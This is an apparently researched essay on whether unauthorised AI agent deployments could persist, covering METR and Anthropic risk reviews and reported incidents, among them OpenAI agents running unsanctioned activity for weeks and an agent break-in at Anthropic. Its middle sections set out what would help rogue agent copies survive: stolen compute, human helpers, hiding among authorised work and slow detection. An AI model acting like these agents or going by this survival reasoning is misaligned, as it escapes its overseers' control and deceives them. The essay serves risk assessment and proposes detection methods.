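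METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. But it also concluded that the agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

OpenAI's agents provided an unplanned test that summer. Their unauthorised activity continued for weeks, mainly because OpenAI took time to start looking. Once it investigated fully, it found the source in a day and withdrew the research model within a week. This fits METR's conclusion well, but it provides little evidence about stealth, because the agents were mostly not trying to hide from people.

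#### What the companies could keep out

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose text OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. But any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR noted a removal only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions.

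METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with these companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These compromises make the report a poor guide to which company is most careful, but they seem less likely to have reversed the main conclusion, which was already uncomfortable for all four.

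METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but had not published a second report by early December.

### The October review of Anthropic

The closest thing to an update covers only Anthropic. In August, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In March, METR had agreed with a rating of "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR also reviewed the new assessment, and its best guess was again that Anthropic had the level right.

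Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

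The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also supports this view. The report first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later considers a model with serious hidden flaws that affect its behaviour everywhere, and rates Anthropic's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. Anthropic thinks such a model is very unlikely to exist, but if one did, preventing a catastrophe would depend heavily on the model not being very good at acting in secret.

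The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the company's monitoring themselves, so when they agreed that the risk was low, they were judging its written case. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could have removed passages or blocked publication, which makes the criticism they published more believable.

A conclusion that depends on agents' limited capabilities needs frequent checking, and checking is becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that AI research abilities were rising quickly while becoming harder to measure. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for Anthropic's July models,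 but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both papers concern AI research, and an agent can be good at research but bad at hiding, though the same general progress would probably improve both skills.

### What helps a group last

Conventional malware can survive for years without anyone controlling it. The Conficker worm of 2008 was still on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2015, long after security companies had cut it off from its makers. It was tiny, and the owners of infected machines barely noticed it. A 27-billion-parameter AI model takes up tens of gigabytes and keeps an expensive processor busy, so somebody is likely to notice a large bill or a slow machine. Smaller models are easier to hide, but they make many more mistakes.

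An agent that rents its computers is also vulnerable because it depends on a hosting company, a payment service and its customers, any of which can stop dealing with it. Copies that share an account tend to be cut off together. Copies of the same model also behave in similar ways, so whatever exposes one may expose the rest. But a hosting company that closes an account usually protects only itself, and a copy hosted elsewhere can keep running until that host notices too.

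Slow detection helps the agents most. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The agent's run had ended long before, so nothing was still spreading, but in the growth model a copy needs only five days to spread. Anthropic then widened its search. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. Such a search depends on models being honest and competent when they check other models' work.

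A large volume of authorised work can also hide unauthorised agents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism of Anthropic that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. It probably is, but each additional authorised agent makes an unauthorised one harder to pick out. However, the company owns the building, the processors and the records, and can switch everything off at once if it is willing to lose the work.

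Human helpers could affect how long such agents last more than any improvement in the models. A person could open a bank account, restart a failed server and explain a suspicious payment, which are the tasks agents do worst or have barely tried. Some people would help for money, and others out of conviction or curiosity. The agents would still depend on people, but their former operator would be unable to stop them. When the weights are public, helpers can also restart the agents after every shutdown, and these restarts would act like the five new copies a day in the growth model.

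Defenders are also getting help from outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Two weeks earlier, METR's president had testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Outside evaluators are most useful against a hidden group of agents inside a developer, but they would do little about copies on rented servers abroad, where removal depends on hosting companies and police who have had no practice at it.

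On present evidence, a group of agents that had to pay its way with honestly earned money would probably not last. A group with stolen computing or a human helper would have a much better chance, but there is hardly any evidence about how long it would last. Agents running inside a developer's own systems could probably last until soon after someone started looking for them.

### Signs that the balance had shifted

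None of the incidents that companies had disclosed by early December 2026 involved agents that covered their own costs or kept running despite a determined search. This is weaker evidence that unauthorized agents couldn't last than it may seem, because a well-hidden group would not be among the disclosed incidents.

The method biologists use to count fish in a lake would help estimate how many unauthorised copies have been missed. Suppose one search method finds 40 copies, a second finds 50, and 20 copies are on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's copies, so it has probably found about half of all copies, which puts the total at about 100. The two searches together found 70, so both missed about 30. The estimate will be too low if copies that avoid one method well also avoid the other well, which is likely. Still, a rise in the estimated number of missed copies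 would be an early warning even if the number found stayed the same.

The most direct evidence would be how long copies survive. If hosting companies recorded when each unauthorised copy started and when they removed it, researchers could compare the average life of a copy with the time it needs to earn enough to pay for another. It would be reassuring if copies lasted two days on average but needed two months to earn that much. If the average life exceeded the time needed, the population could grow without any help, and it would be dangerous even while it was small. Regrowth after a large shutdown would also indicate that the population could grow without help, provided investigators could rule out a person restarting it.

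METR concluded in March that agents can't make a large deployment robust. A company could test this with volunteers and a fixed number of planted agents. Investigators would know that an unauthorised group was running, but not where or how large it was, and would have a week to find it. If they repeatedly missed a sizeable part of the group, or couldn't shut it down after finding it, METR's conclusion would no longer hold. The company could repeat the exercise with each new model. If each generation took longer to find than the one before, the defenders would be falling behind, even if they still found every agent.
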